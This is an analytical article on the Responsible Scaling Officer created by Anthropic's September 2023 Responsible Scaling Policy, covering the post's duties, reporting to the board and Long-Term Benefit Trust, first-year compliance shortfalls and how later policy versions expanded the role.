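# The Responsible Scaling Officer in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023)

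## The policy that created the post

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee of the AI company Anthropic who must ensure that it follows its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of public commitments on when it may train and deploy more capable models. Anthropic created the post in version 1.0 of the policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy is more than twenty pages long, but only three of its sentences concern the officer (Anthropic, 2023). One makes the officer responsible for the proper execution of the commitments, and the other two cover reports to the company's board and to a body of outside trustees.

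According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of AI companies' safety policies, only Anthropic had such an officer. The policy has changed a good deal since 2023. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July that year.

### What Anthropic committed itself to

Version 1.0 deals only with catastrophic risk. Anthropic defined this as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other work at the company addressed misinformation, bias and privacy, and a footnote excludes broader social changes in which AI plays an indirect part. Anthropic considered two ways a model could cause a catastrophe: people might misuse it, for instance to make biological weapons, or it might act on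 its own and spread in ways its makers never intended.

The policy centers on a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level pairs a degree of capability with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic must have containment measures in place before it trains or stores a model, and deployment measures before anyone uses it. The containment measures mainly protect against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

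ASL-1 covers systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covers models with early signs of dangerous capabilities that are still too unreliable, or too close to what a search engine offers, to matter much. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised that before training an ASL-3 model, it would have security strong enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights. It also promised not to deploy one until world-class experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help out of it.

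Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but committed to defining it before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It admitted that this meant "building the airplane while flying it". It expected the ASL-3 requirements to become relevant within a year or two, which was about right, since it activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025.

The scheme therefore committed Anthropic to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements of the corresponding level. Anthropic called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a short statement it wrote for the British government's work on the same subject.

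Such a pause requires noticing in time that a model is approaching the next level, so Anthropic set a schedule of evaluations. It would test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computation that a model's training would have taken without any improvement in technique, so a better algorithm raises it just as more hardware would. The three-monthly tests catch gains that need no big new training run, such as those from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or better tools.

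Anthropic paired the fourfold interval with a safety buffer. It aimed for its tests to trigger a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the capability of concern. A model that narrowly avoids triggering the warning at one test can grow at most fourfold in effective compute before the next, which keeps it below the sixfold mark.

If a test gave warning, training could continue only with the next level's containment measures in place. If those were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the model. If the test proved too cautious, the company would write a new one and amend the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the measures were in place, and if it had already passed that level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights.

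### Why the policy needed someone to carry it out

Several teams have to keep these promises. Security engineers have to protect the weights, the training team has to stop for tests, product staff may have to hold back a release, and financial planners have to allow for a pause. Some deadlines also depend on technical progress rather than a date, such as the definition of ASL-4, which was due once an ASL-3 model was in prospect. Without a named person in charge, each team could assume that another was keeping track.

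Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the general idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, illustrated the problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). One ASL-3 goal was to make models resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. This required Anthropic to build filters into its production systems, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, rule on exemption requests, and get partner companies to run the same filters on their own platforms. Much of this depended on busy people with other priorities and their own ideas about what was dangerous. By then, the officer met regularly with staff in many departments to coordinate the work. Karnofsky was describing a later and larger Anthropic, but version 1.0 already contained the commitments that made such coordination necessary.

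The other reason is Anthropic's incentives, since it writes the tests, runs them and earns money from the models that pass. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, acknowledged this in an interview for VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks*, saying that "there is a temptation to make the tests too easy". He gave this as the reason changes to the policy need the board's approval. The worry applies equally to carrying out the policy, since a company can weaken a commitment without changing its wording, by doing the work badly or late.

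Nick Joseph, another co-founder, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, in May 2024 that the RSP puts safety teams under the same commercial pressure as product teams. Once a model reaches ASL-3, unfinished safeguards hold up the company's revenue. Joseph saw this as a strength because it rewards success at safety, not just effort. But the same pressure gives people a motive to call a safeguard finished before it is, which is a reason to make someone answerable for whether the work is done.

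### Where the policy came from

ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, developed the general idea of a responsible scaling policy with Paul Christiano. The group was then part of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, and announced its current name, METR, in December 2023. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic described its commitments as "in the spirit of" this framework and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice and collaboration.

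ARC Evals set out the framework in public on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, as the post is now credited, it listed five components of a good policy:

- Limits are the observations about dangerous capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe.
- Protections are the safeguards needed to contain catastrophic risk.
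- Evaluation means procedures for catching early warning signs promptly.
- Response means readiness to pause if capabilities pass the limits and protections cannot quickly catch up.
- Accountability covers how the policy is kept honest, and it is the component that bears on the officer.

On accountability, ARC Evals asked how a developer ensures that its "commitments are executed as intended". It also asked how stakeholders can verify this, what room there is for third-party criticism, and how the developer avoids changing its policy in a rushed or opaque way. Anthropic's policy addresses the first question in similar words by requiring the officer to ensure that the commitments "are executed properly".

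Anthropic and ARC Evals both treated faithful execution as a problem that a policy has to solve, though a developer could solve it without an officer, for example with an outside auditor or a committee. The evidence does not show that the role was ARC Evals' idea. The two organisations were working together before either published, so the similar wording could have passed in either direction, and ARC Evals' blog post, which cites Anthropic's announcement in a footnote, does not mention an officer.

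Formal safeguards of this general kind had broad support among experts surveyed some four months before the RSP appeared. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society on 50 practices that leading AI developers might adopt, ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to risk management and outside scrutiny. The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023 and received 51 responses. A majority of respondents agreed with each practice except one, and average agreement across the list was 1.39 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The survey does not show where Anthropic's drafters got the idea of the post, and no known source records who proposed it.

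Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an international summit on AI safety in autumn 2023 that the RSP had taken 10 to 20% of the chief executive's time for three months. Amodei described writing several drafts from scratch and devising and proposing the ASL system, but did not say who proposed the Responsible Scaling Officer. An unnamed co-founder spent half their time on the policy during the same period. Amodei offered this as a lesson for other companies, because such involvement shows employees that the leadership takes the policy seriously.

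### The officer among eight procedural commitments

Anthropic drew a line between the ASLs, which set out what must be true of its models and its security, and a list of procedural commitments meant to make the system transparent and trustworthy in operation. There are eight of these, and they apply at every safety level:

1. **Updates.** The board must approve any change to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
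2. **Distribution partners.** Contracts must bind companies that distribute Anthropic's models to the same or similar safety measures.
3. **Internal procedures.** Anthropic will document and test its safety procedures, including the one for pausing training.
4. **Planning for a pause.** Anthropic will manage its plans and finances so that it can support a pause.
5. **Publication.** Anthropic will share evaluation results with the public after deployment, where possible.
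6. **Informing the governing bodies.** Anthropic will promptly share the results of ASL evaluations with the board and the Trust.
7. **Responsible Scaling Officer.** A designated member of staff will see that the commitments are carried out, and will report to the board and the Trust.
8. **Reporting of non-compliance.** Anthropic will set up a policy that lets staff report breaches anonymously, as part of reaching ASL-3.

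Under items 6 and 7, the same people receive both evaluation results, which show how dangerous the models are becoming, and the officer's reports on whether Anthropic is keeping its commitments. If a model scored well below the ASL-3 threshold while Anthropic was months behind on security, only the officer's report would be sure to include the delay. Item 8 might have offered a second channel for reporting such problems, but Anthropic did not have to create it until ASL-3. Until then, the officer was the only channel in version 1.0 dedicated to reporting failures to implement the policy.

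### The board and the Trust in September 2023

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against stockholders' financial interests. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The board oversees the company and selects its chief executive. It also formally approved the RSP.

In an ordinary corporation the stockholders elect the directors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's public introduction of the Trust, describes a plan to give part of that power to people with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a growing number of directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), lawyers who helped design the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this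 number would start at one of five and rise to two, then three. The increases depended on time and fundraising, but the Trust was due to elect a majority of the board within four years regardless. Most of its power over the board was therefore still in the future when the officer's post was created.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees for one-year terms after a year-long search, and the trustees were to elect their successors. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl ran the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Zach Robinson was interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US. The fifth was Paul Christiano, who helped devise the framework behind the RSP and also sat on one of the two bodies that were to receive the officer's reports.

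The trustees were not fully independent, because a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without their consent. Anthropic defended this provision by saying that the structure was an experiment. The trustees could ask the company for any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but Morley and colleagues explain that it could refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The right to ask was also of little use if the trustees did not know that something had gone wrong. Under the RSP, they were to receive both the evaluation results and the officer's reports without having to ask.

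## What the officer had to do

Item 7 of the procedural commitments required the officer to ensure that Anthropic carried out its commitments properly, to report on this to the board and the Trust every quarter, and to send an update sooner if something went badly wrong. The main terms in all three duties are ordinary words that Anthropic did not define, so how much the officer had to do depends partly on how one reads them.

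### Ensuring that the commitments are "executed properly"

The item begins by stating that there "is a designated member of staff" with this responsibility. The post therefore existed from the day the policy took effect, unlike the anonymous reporting channel in item 8. Because the officer had to be a member of staff, an outside auditor could not fill the role. Anthropic did not name the officer in the policy, set a rank for the post or require it to be full-time.

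The officer is "responsible for ensuring" a result that other people produce. Engineers secure the weights and researchers run the tests. The officer has to find out whether they have done so and act if they have not, so only collecting progress reports would not be enough.

The officer had to ensure that "our Responsible Scaling Commitments are executed properly". Version 1.0 capitalizes the term as if it were defined, but never defines it. It most likely means the five elements that Anthropic listed as its initial commitments: the ASL-2 measures, the ASL-3 measures, the promise to define ASL-4, the evaluation protocol and the procedural commitments. On that reading, the officer's remit included the model cards that describe each significant new model to the public, the records of ASL-3 models' inputs and outputs (to be kept for at least 30 days), and the contracts with distributors. It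 also included item 7 itself, so an officer who missed a quarterly report would have to list that as a deficiency in the next one.

"Properly" is harder to define, because some commitments are much easier to check than others. Dates are enough to show whether Anthropic ran its three-monthly tests on time. But Anthropic must also run them with "close to our best capabilities elicitation techniques" (methods of drawing out whatever a model can do) and share the results with the board "promptly". Version 1.0 does not specify who decides what is close enough or prompt enough.

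It is also unclear whether proper execution means following the letter of a commitment or achieving its purpose. One sentence in the evaluation protocol suggests purpose, because it describes "correct execution of this scheme" by its outcome, which is that Anthropic's models stay slightly below the level of real concern and Anthropic pauses unless the next safeguards are ready. But when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, it measured itself against "the full letter" of the requirements. Version 2.0, published the same day, made the officer responsible for ensuring that the policy is "designed and implemented effectively", which is closer to a test of purpose.

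### The quarterly report

The officer's second duty was to share "a report on implementation status" with the board and the Trust each quarter, "explicitly noting any deficiencies in implementation". "Any" includes trivial shortfalls, and "explicitly" means that directors and trustees should not have to infer them from omissions. A report would meet the duty if it arrived every quarter, covered all the commitments and listed every shortfall the officer knew of. Anthropic did not prescribe a format or require supporting evidence, and the board and the Trust did not have to respond.

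Implementation status covers more than compliance, because many of the commitments were not yet due. In September 2023, for example, Anthropic was still preparing its ASL-3 security. If that work fell six months behind, the company would not have broken a commitment, but it would be more likely to have to pause later. Version 1.0 doesn't specify whether such a delay counts as a deficiency, but a report on implementation status should mention it either way.

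There is some evidence that Anthropic tracked work of this kind. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) reports that the company gave the board and the Trust regular updates, and sent all employees quarterly updates on its progress towards future safeguards. It does not explain how the staff updates related to the officer's reports.

In item 6, Anthropic separately promises to share evaluation results with the board and the Trust, but does not specify who must do so. The officer must still ensure that this commitment, like the others, is carried out properly. If nobody sent the results, the officer would have to correct that and report it.

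Evaluation results and reports on implementation can overlap. When Anthropic evaluated its Claude 3 Opus model, an internal team assigned to challenge the company's safety work wrote about the possibility that the tests had not brought out the model's full abilities. Anthropic shared these comments with the board alongside the evaluation report and summarised them for the US Department of Commerce. Weak testing falls under item 6 because it makes a result less reliable, but it may also be a failure to carry out the policy, which is a matter for the officer.

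Item 7 includes no duty to publish. In item 5, Anthropic promises to publish evaluation results where possible, but not reports on implementation. Anthropic's public page of RSP documents and updates includes none of the officer's quarterly reports. In version 2.0, Anthropic promised to release information periodically about internal reports of possible non-compliance, but it still chooses what to disclose.

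British government guidance from October 2023 recommended that companies let outsiders verify that they carry out such policies as intended. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compared version 1.0 with this guidance and concluded that outside checks should begin earlier. Anthropic had suggested external audits only in its tentative sketch of ASL-4. The paper called for outsiders to verify all evaluation results from ASL-3 onward, so an employee's private report to the board would not be enough.

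### Early updates on substantial failures

The third duty is to share "ad hoc updates sooner if there are any substantial implementation failures". These updates presumably go to the board and the Trust, like the quarterly reports, though the sentence doesn't specify a recipient. It also sets no deadline other than "sooner", which only means before the next quarterly report. If a failure came to light the day after one report, an update eleven weeks later would still technically comply.

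The line between a deficiency and a substantial failure is also unclear. "Substantial" could refer to how far Anthropic departed from its commitments, in which case skipping a whole round of tests on a weak model would count, even though it posed little danger. It could instead refer to how much danger resulted, in which case a small lapse, such as leaving one former employee with access to a very capable model's weights, could count because it might lead to disaster.

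In version 2.0, Anthropic sorted cases of non-compliance by risk. The officer had to notify the board promptly of those that posed "material risk", and could leave those that posed minimal additional risk to quarterly summaries. It was still unclear how to report cases in between. In version 3.4, Anthropic similarly promises to tell the board promptly if it substantiates a report of non-compliance that involves a material safety risk, and says it may also tell the public.

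Whichever test applies, someone has to judge how serious a failure is before an update is required. Under version 1.0 that person was in practice the officer, who was also responsible for preventing the failure. If the officer played down a problem, the board would learn of it up to three months later than it otherwise would have.

### The first-year review

In October 2024 Anthropic published the findings of its first review of how well it had followed the policy. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) mentions three kinds of shortfall, and the fuller account on the company's RSP page adds a fourth. Item 7 can be tested against these real cases.

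The simplest case was a set of evaluations that Anthropic finished three days after the three-month interval ran out. Anthropic explained that its teams used the time to improve their elicitation, and that the policy had defined the interval ambiguously. On a strict reading, the officer had not ensured proper execution, though waiting three days for better tests may well have served the policy's purpose. Either way, the delay was a deficiency, however small, and item 7 required the officer to note it in the quarterly report. It would hardly count as a substantial failure unless the model was close to ASL-3.

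Another shortfall concerned five sample tasks in version 1.0 for testing whether a model could act on its own, such as writing a simple computer worm that spreads to unprotected machines. Anthropic had called these tasks placeholders and expected them to change substantially. It later changed them without amending the policy, and acknowledged in the review that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment, which would have needed the board's approval. The changelog of version 2.0 supports that reading. Anthropic explained there that it gave up fixed tests partly because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve in advance.

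Whether this was a deficiency therefore depends on how the ambiguity is resolved, and version 1.0 gave nobody the job of resolving it. The safer course for an officer in doubt would have been to report the change. Anthropic believed the new tasks were a stronger test, and they may have been, but the board could not guard against tests that were too easy if it did not know the tests had changed.

The review also found that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting (having a model reason step by step before it answers) and best-of-N (taking the best of a model's several attempts). This omission is potentially more serious than a late test, because a model that testers have not pushed hard enough looks safer than it is, and every later decision under the policy depends on the results. It falls short of the promise to use techniques close to Anthropic's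 best, so it belonged in a quarterly report.

It is harder to say whether the weak elicitation called for an early update. Anthropic thought that the missing techniques might have produced "slightly better model performance" and that its models were still far enough from the thresholds. Anderson-Samways and colleagues had warned seven months earlier that chain-of-thought prompting can greatly improve what a model can do. The size of the effect varies by task, so the answer depends on how far the model was from the threshold. The quarterly report was enough for a model well short of ASL-3, but leaving out the techniques could have hidden that a model near the threshold had crossed it.

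The fourth shortfall appears only in the fuller account. In one unnamed domain, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer. It relied on observation and rough predictions because it had no techniques for predicting the buffer with confidence. The officer could not have fully fixed this, since nobody knew how to do what the policy asked. That made reporting more important, because the board had approved a policy that relied on the buffer and needed to know that in this domain it was a rough guess. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, so this would be another matter for the quarterly report.

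Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. If that is right, none of them required an early update under a test based on danger. But this was the company's own judgement, and no public record shows whether the officer had already told the board and the Trust about any of them.

The review also raises a doubt about the quarterly reports. Several were due during the year, yet Anthropic described this as its first review of how well it had kept to the policy, and concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance. The reports may have been candid but incomplete, because the officer could report only the deficiencies that someone had found.

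### A hypothetical case: a model passes ASL-3 too early

Version 1.0 set out what Anthropic had to do if it tested a model halfway through training and found that it had already passed ASL-3, while the security measures for that level were still months from completion. After locking down access to the weights, the company had to convene senior figures, including the chief executive and the head of information security, to decide whether to delete the weights. A detailed investigation and a change to the policy had to follow. As far as is publicly known, this situation never arose under version 1.0.

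The officer's first duty would be to make sure all of this happened, including the less urgent steps, which are the easiest to neglect once the crisis has passed. Version 1.0 does not list the officer among those who must attend the meeting, but the list is not exhaustive.

The officer would almost certainly owe the board and the Trust an early update too. Anthropic had committed to pausing before a model's capabilities outstripped its containment measures, and in this case it would have paused too late. Anthropic called such an event a "failure". One could object that if every test took place on time and the model improved faster than anyone expected, the failure was in the policy's design, not its implementation. On that narrow reading, the third duty would not apply. The board and the Trust should still hear of the result under item 6, but no particular person would have to tell them.

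The timing is a weakness on either reading, because executives could decide whether to delete the weights before the officer had told any director or trustee what had happened. The lockdown and the meeting must happen "immediately" and the evaluation results must reach the board and the Trust "promptly", but the officer's update only has to come "sooner" than the next quarterly report.

The public might never find out, because Anthropic promised to publish evaluation results only after deployment, and it might never deploy this model. Anthropic wouldn't have to tell a government either. Anderson-Samways and colleagues found that version 1.0 mentioned contact with governments only for an extreme emergency in which Anthropic wanted to loosen its restrictions. In version 2.0, Anthropic partly fixed this by promising to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2.

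## Where the officer stood in the company

Anthropic gave the officer a duty to see that the company kept its commitments but listed no powers for doing so. Under item 7, the officer is a member of staff and reports to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The item does not specify who appoints or dismisses the officer, who manages the officer day to day, or whether the officer has a budget or a team. It also does not mention any power to stop a training run or a release. Anthropic may have settled some of these points internally, since a public policy would not necessarily include such details.

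### Authority in version 1.0

The officer's duty to ensure that Anthropic pauses training is a weak basis for inferring the power to order a pause. Companies often hold people responsible for results they cannot command, and a pause could cost Anthropic a great deal of money.

The officer had less need of such a power when the rules were clear. If a test gave warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, the policy required a pause, and the officer only had to point this out. Disagreements about the facts were harder to settle. For example, Anthropic promised a thorough analysis of whether a test had been too cautious, but did not say who would decide. An officer who disagreed with the research team could report the disagreement, but had no stated right to overrule the team.

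The direct line to the board and the Trust was the officer's main source of independence. Item 7 does not require the report to go through the chief executive, so the officer could tell directors about a problem that executives preferred to play down, but it also doesn't stop executives from reviewing the report first. The officer's independence also depended on who could dismiss them. If the chief executive could, as is usual in most companies, the officer had to report on the failings of someone who controlled their job. Banks commonly require the board to approve the appointment and removal of the chief risk officer for this reason, but Version 1.0 has no such rule.

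### Who made the decisions

The officer was not among the decision-makers Anthropic did name. The board had to approve changes to the policy, which also gave it some control over training, because if an overcautious test halted training, Anthropic could not resume without amending the policy. The amendment did not need the officer's approval.

The policy named only the chief executive and the chief information security officer as participants in the emergency meeting to decide whether to delete the weights of a model that had reached the next safety level before the required safeguards were in place. It did not specify who would call the meeting, or what would happen if the chief information security officer wanted to delete the weights and the chief executive did not. The Responsible Scaling Officer would probably have known better than most which safeguards were missing, but could attend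 only if the executives chose to invite them.

Anthropic also planned for the possibility that it had underestimated the capabilities of a model already in use. It would stop offering the model to new customers and check whether any existing use amounted to a safety emergency. If so, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly. Version 1.0 does not specify who would declare the emergency or judge which safeguards were sufficient, although these decisions could affect revenue.

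The policy did not name anyone to make smaller decisions either. Anthropic would consider switching off its automated misuse detection for a few extremely low-risk uses, case by case, and it promised to check distributors' contracts against the policy. The officer had to make sure both were done properly, but it is unclear whether the officer could refuse an exception or block a contract.

### A manager or a check on managers

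Risk managers often divide the work of controlling risk into "lines". The first line is the people who run the business and manage the risks it creates, such as bank staff who approve loans. The second line is a separate risk or compliance team that monitors the first and challenges its decisions. Many companies also have internal auditors, who check both groups on the board's behalf.

The officer's post has features of the first two lines. Reporting every deficiency to the board is typical second-line work, but responsibility for proper execution is closer to the first line, especially if the officer directs the people doing the work. The combination is awkward because each deficiency the officer reports is also evidence that they have not fully done their own job, whereas a compliance officer who reports that another department's tests are late risks little personally.

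There are practical reasons to combine the two. Someone who only monitors depends on others for information and cannot fix the problems they find. A young company may also have too little work for a separate department, particularly when many of its commitments are still plans. But a board that receives only the officer's report relies on a form of self-assessment.

The two kinds of work were still closely linked a year later. In October 2024, Anthropic described an RSP team responsible for "policy drafting, assurance, and cross-company execution". Assurance means checking that the work is sound, so one team was helping to write the rules, carry them out and check the result. Anthropic may have separated these tasks within the team, but the description includes no such separation.

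*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* expects a company to specify both who does the work and who verifies it. The assessment gave Anthropic 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. The median among the 12 companies was zero, and the next-highest score was 25%, shared by G42, Cohere and Microsoft. These scores are for later policies, not version 1.0, and they measure what companies had written down rather than how well it worked. Anthropic had documented such a post in more detail than its competitors, but its score doesn't show that the officer was independent of the people doing the work. The assessment also found that independent oversight was largely absent across the industry, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

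### Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan

The first officer was Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief technology officer. In an announcement on 15 October 2024, Anthropic said that McCandlish had held the role "over the last year", and it also named the second officer. It is unclear whether the company had publicly named McCandlish as the officer before then.

There is a good case for choosing someone like McCandlish. The officer had to judge technical questions that a compliance specialist from another industry would have struggled with, such as whether testers had drawn out nearly everything a model could do. A chief technology officer can also get busy engineers to change their priorities, which matters because the written policy gave the scaling officer no power over them. A co-founder can probably disagree with the chief executive at less personal risk than a junior employee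 could.

The argument against giving the role to a chief technology officer is that the executive has other goals. A chief technology officer is normally responsible for improving the company's technology and delivering it on time, and a pause in training would interfere with both. McCandlish may therefore have had to report on work while also managing it. A co-founder is also likely to have a large personal stake in the company's success, and staff may hesitate to report a rule violation to a senior executive who supports the project involved. The board had to rely heavily on one person's integrity, though this doesn't mean that McCandlish did the job badly. McCandlish had publicly warned in 2023 about the temptation to make tests too easy.

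McCandlish may also have been short of time, since he had another demanding job. When Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over, Anthropic said that McCandlish had overseen the policy's initial implementation and would now concentrate on his duties as chief technology officer. At the same time, Anthropic advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the many teams involved. This suggests that the work had become too much for one executive to do alongside another job, though the only reason Anthropic gave for the new position was that it wanted to scale up its efforts.

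Kaplan's appointment kept the post with a senior insider. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, states that after the sale a company belonging to the seven co-founders is to hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. McCandlish and Kaplan are both among those co-founders. The filing also lists the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a director and the president, Daniela Amodei, as chair of the board. An officer with a complaint about the company's leadership would therefore be taking it to a board that includes two of the company's leaders.

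### What Anthropic added to the role

Later versions of the policy gave the officer several powers that version 1.0 had left unassigned.

| Task | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving training or deployment decisions | No named person | Officer and chief executive | Officer and chief executive, with board and Trust approval in some cases |
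| Making sure there are enough resources | No named person | Officer | Officer |
| Reviewing major contracts | No named person | Officer | Officer |
| Settling unclear points in the policy | No named person | Officer or chief executive | Officer |
| Proposing changes to the policy | No named person | Officer and chief executive | Officer and chief executive |
| Receiving reports of non-compliance | No named person | Officer | Officer or another recipient |

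The changelog of version 2.0 describes the change as "expanding the duties of the Responsible Scaling Officer". This suggests that the officer did not formally have these powers before, although McCandlish may have exercised some of them as chief technology officer.

The most important addition to the officer's role in version 2.0 was a part in deciding whether a model was safe enough. Staff wrote reports presenting the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive and the officer then made what Anthropic called the "ultimate determination" and decided any questions about deployment. They had to inform the board and the Trust before deploying a model, but did not need approval from either.

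Anthropic did not explain what would happen if the chief executive and the officer disagreed. The policy's wording gives the decision to both of them, which suggests that both had to agree and that the officer could veto a release. If the chief executive had the last word, the officer was instead an influential adviser. The outcome of a real dispute would also depend on whether the chief executive could replace the officer.

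The officer could restrain training without the chief executive in one case. If an assessment placed a model just below a danger threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until stronger safeguards were in place. This power was narrow but much more definite than anything in item 7.

These changes gave the officer more power but less independence. Someone who has approved a release is poorly placed to check whether the company should have approved it. Anthropic partly made up for this by asking internal teams to criticise the reports and by promising to commission an outside review about once a year. The reviewers would check whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

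In version 3.4, Anthropic still describes the officer as a designated member of staff, now responsible for the policy's implementation. The officer and the chief executive approve the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic sets out the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. They also decide on any deployment or development plans that follow. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models make much of the risk unavoidable, the board and the Trust must also explicitly approve the report. The governance section still doesn't specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them.

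### Who received reports of non-compliance

Version 1.0 promised an anonymous channel for reporting breaches, with "an appropriate reporting chain", but did not specify who would be on it. The officer was an obvious candidate, because the officer needed to know about breaches to correct them. But a report that Anthropic had failed to carry out its policy would often concern the officer's own work.

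Under version 2.0, anonymous reports went to the officer, and Anthropic promised to protect staff from retaliation. It also promised a way to take a report to a board member if the report concerned the officer's own conduct. This option covers a claim that the officer hid a failed test, but it is less clear whether it covers a claim that Anthropic released a model too early, when the officer was one of the two people who approved the release.

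Version 3.4 lets staff send reports to the officer or to someone else, and the recipients must include at least one executive who does not work under the officer. Anthropic evidently expects that some executives might work under the officer, which implies a much more senior post than "member of staff" suggests. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

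In March 2026, Anthropic also published a revised policy on such reports, which lets employees ask informally about possible violations. This should help where the rules are vague, because employees can check whether something counts as a breach before accusing anyone.

### The Trust as a recipient

The officer's reports to the Trust were useful only if the trustees could understand them and act on them. In September 2023, the Trust did not yet have most of its planned power over the board, and version 1.0 gave it no power to stop a training run or replace the officer. A trustee who left after a single one-year term would have had only about four quarterly reports from which to learn what a good one looks like, and noticing what is missing from a report is harder still.

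The Trust has since become more powerful. According to the stock market filing, the directors the Trust elects will make up a majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the founders and employees together can still overrule the Trust, and thinks it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Anthropic lists AI safety among the trustees' intended areas of expertise, along with national security, public policy and social enterprise. But if Mowshowitz is right, the trustees might notice that a report was late but miss that the tests it described were weak.

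The officer's direct reporting to the Trust has also become less distinct. Under version 2.0, the officer regularly updated the board on non-compliance, while the Trust received the reports on capabilities and safeguards. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also had to brief the Trust regularly on model training, evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses. Because Anthropic gives these briefings, the trustees still depend on its account of its own work.

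One alternative would be a liaison who works inside Anthropic on the Trust's behalf and whom the chief executive cannot dismiss. The liaison could follow up on a vague answer or talk to the engineers whose work a briefing described. But Anthropic would have to give the liaison access to very sensitive information, and staff might be guarded with someone they saw as an inspector.

In April 2026, Anthropic adopted a more limited safeguard that lets the Trust ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and requires the Trust's approval of the reviewers. Risk Reports must cover missed safety goals and noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in earlier reports, so such a review gives the trustees an independent view of some implementation failures. The yearly outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures is closer to what the officer originally had to report, but version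 3.4 does not require Anthropic to share the results with the Trust.

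## How Anthropic and early commentators presented the role

Anthropic's (2023) announcement of the policy on 19 September does not mention the Responsible Scaling Officer. Most of it explains the AI Safety Levels. Anthropic wrote that the board had approved the policy and would have to approve any changes after consulting the Trust. It then referred readers to the full document for "a number of procedural safeguards to ensure the integrity of the evaluation process". The officer may have been one of these safeguards, but the phrase covers only part of the job, because the officer also had to ensure that Anthropic kept its other commitments, including those on security and contracts with distributors.

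Anthropic hoped that other companies would draw on the policy, which it compared to the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product goes on sale. But a company that read only the announcement would have learned what Anthropic planned to test for, and not that it had put someone in charge of making sure the tests happened. The announcement was short, though, and the safety levels were new to most readers.

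An Anthropic employee also posted the announcement on a forum for AI safety researchers. The employee added a passage about the Trust and its five trustees but nothing about the officer, who was supposed to report to the trustees every quarter.

Anthropic gave the British government even less detail. In October 2023, it answered the government's questions on nine areas of AI safety, which are listed in *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023). The answer on responsible capability scaling reused much of the launch announcement but left out the paragraph on the board, the Trust and the procedural safeguards. The officer does not appear in that answer or in at least three others, those on *Red teaming and model evaluations*, *Security controls including securing model weights* and *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*. The omission means little in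 the security answer, which is only a few sentences long, or in the reporting answer, which concerns how AI developers should warn each other about risks they discover.

VentureBeat didn't mention the officer either, although it interviewed Sam McCandlish, who already held the post or was about to take it. It introduced McCandlish only as a co-founder. The article credited the policy with "independent oversight", meaning that the board had to approve changes. McCandlish conceded that this requirement could slow Anthropic's response to new safety concerns.

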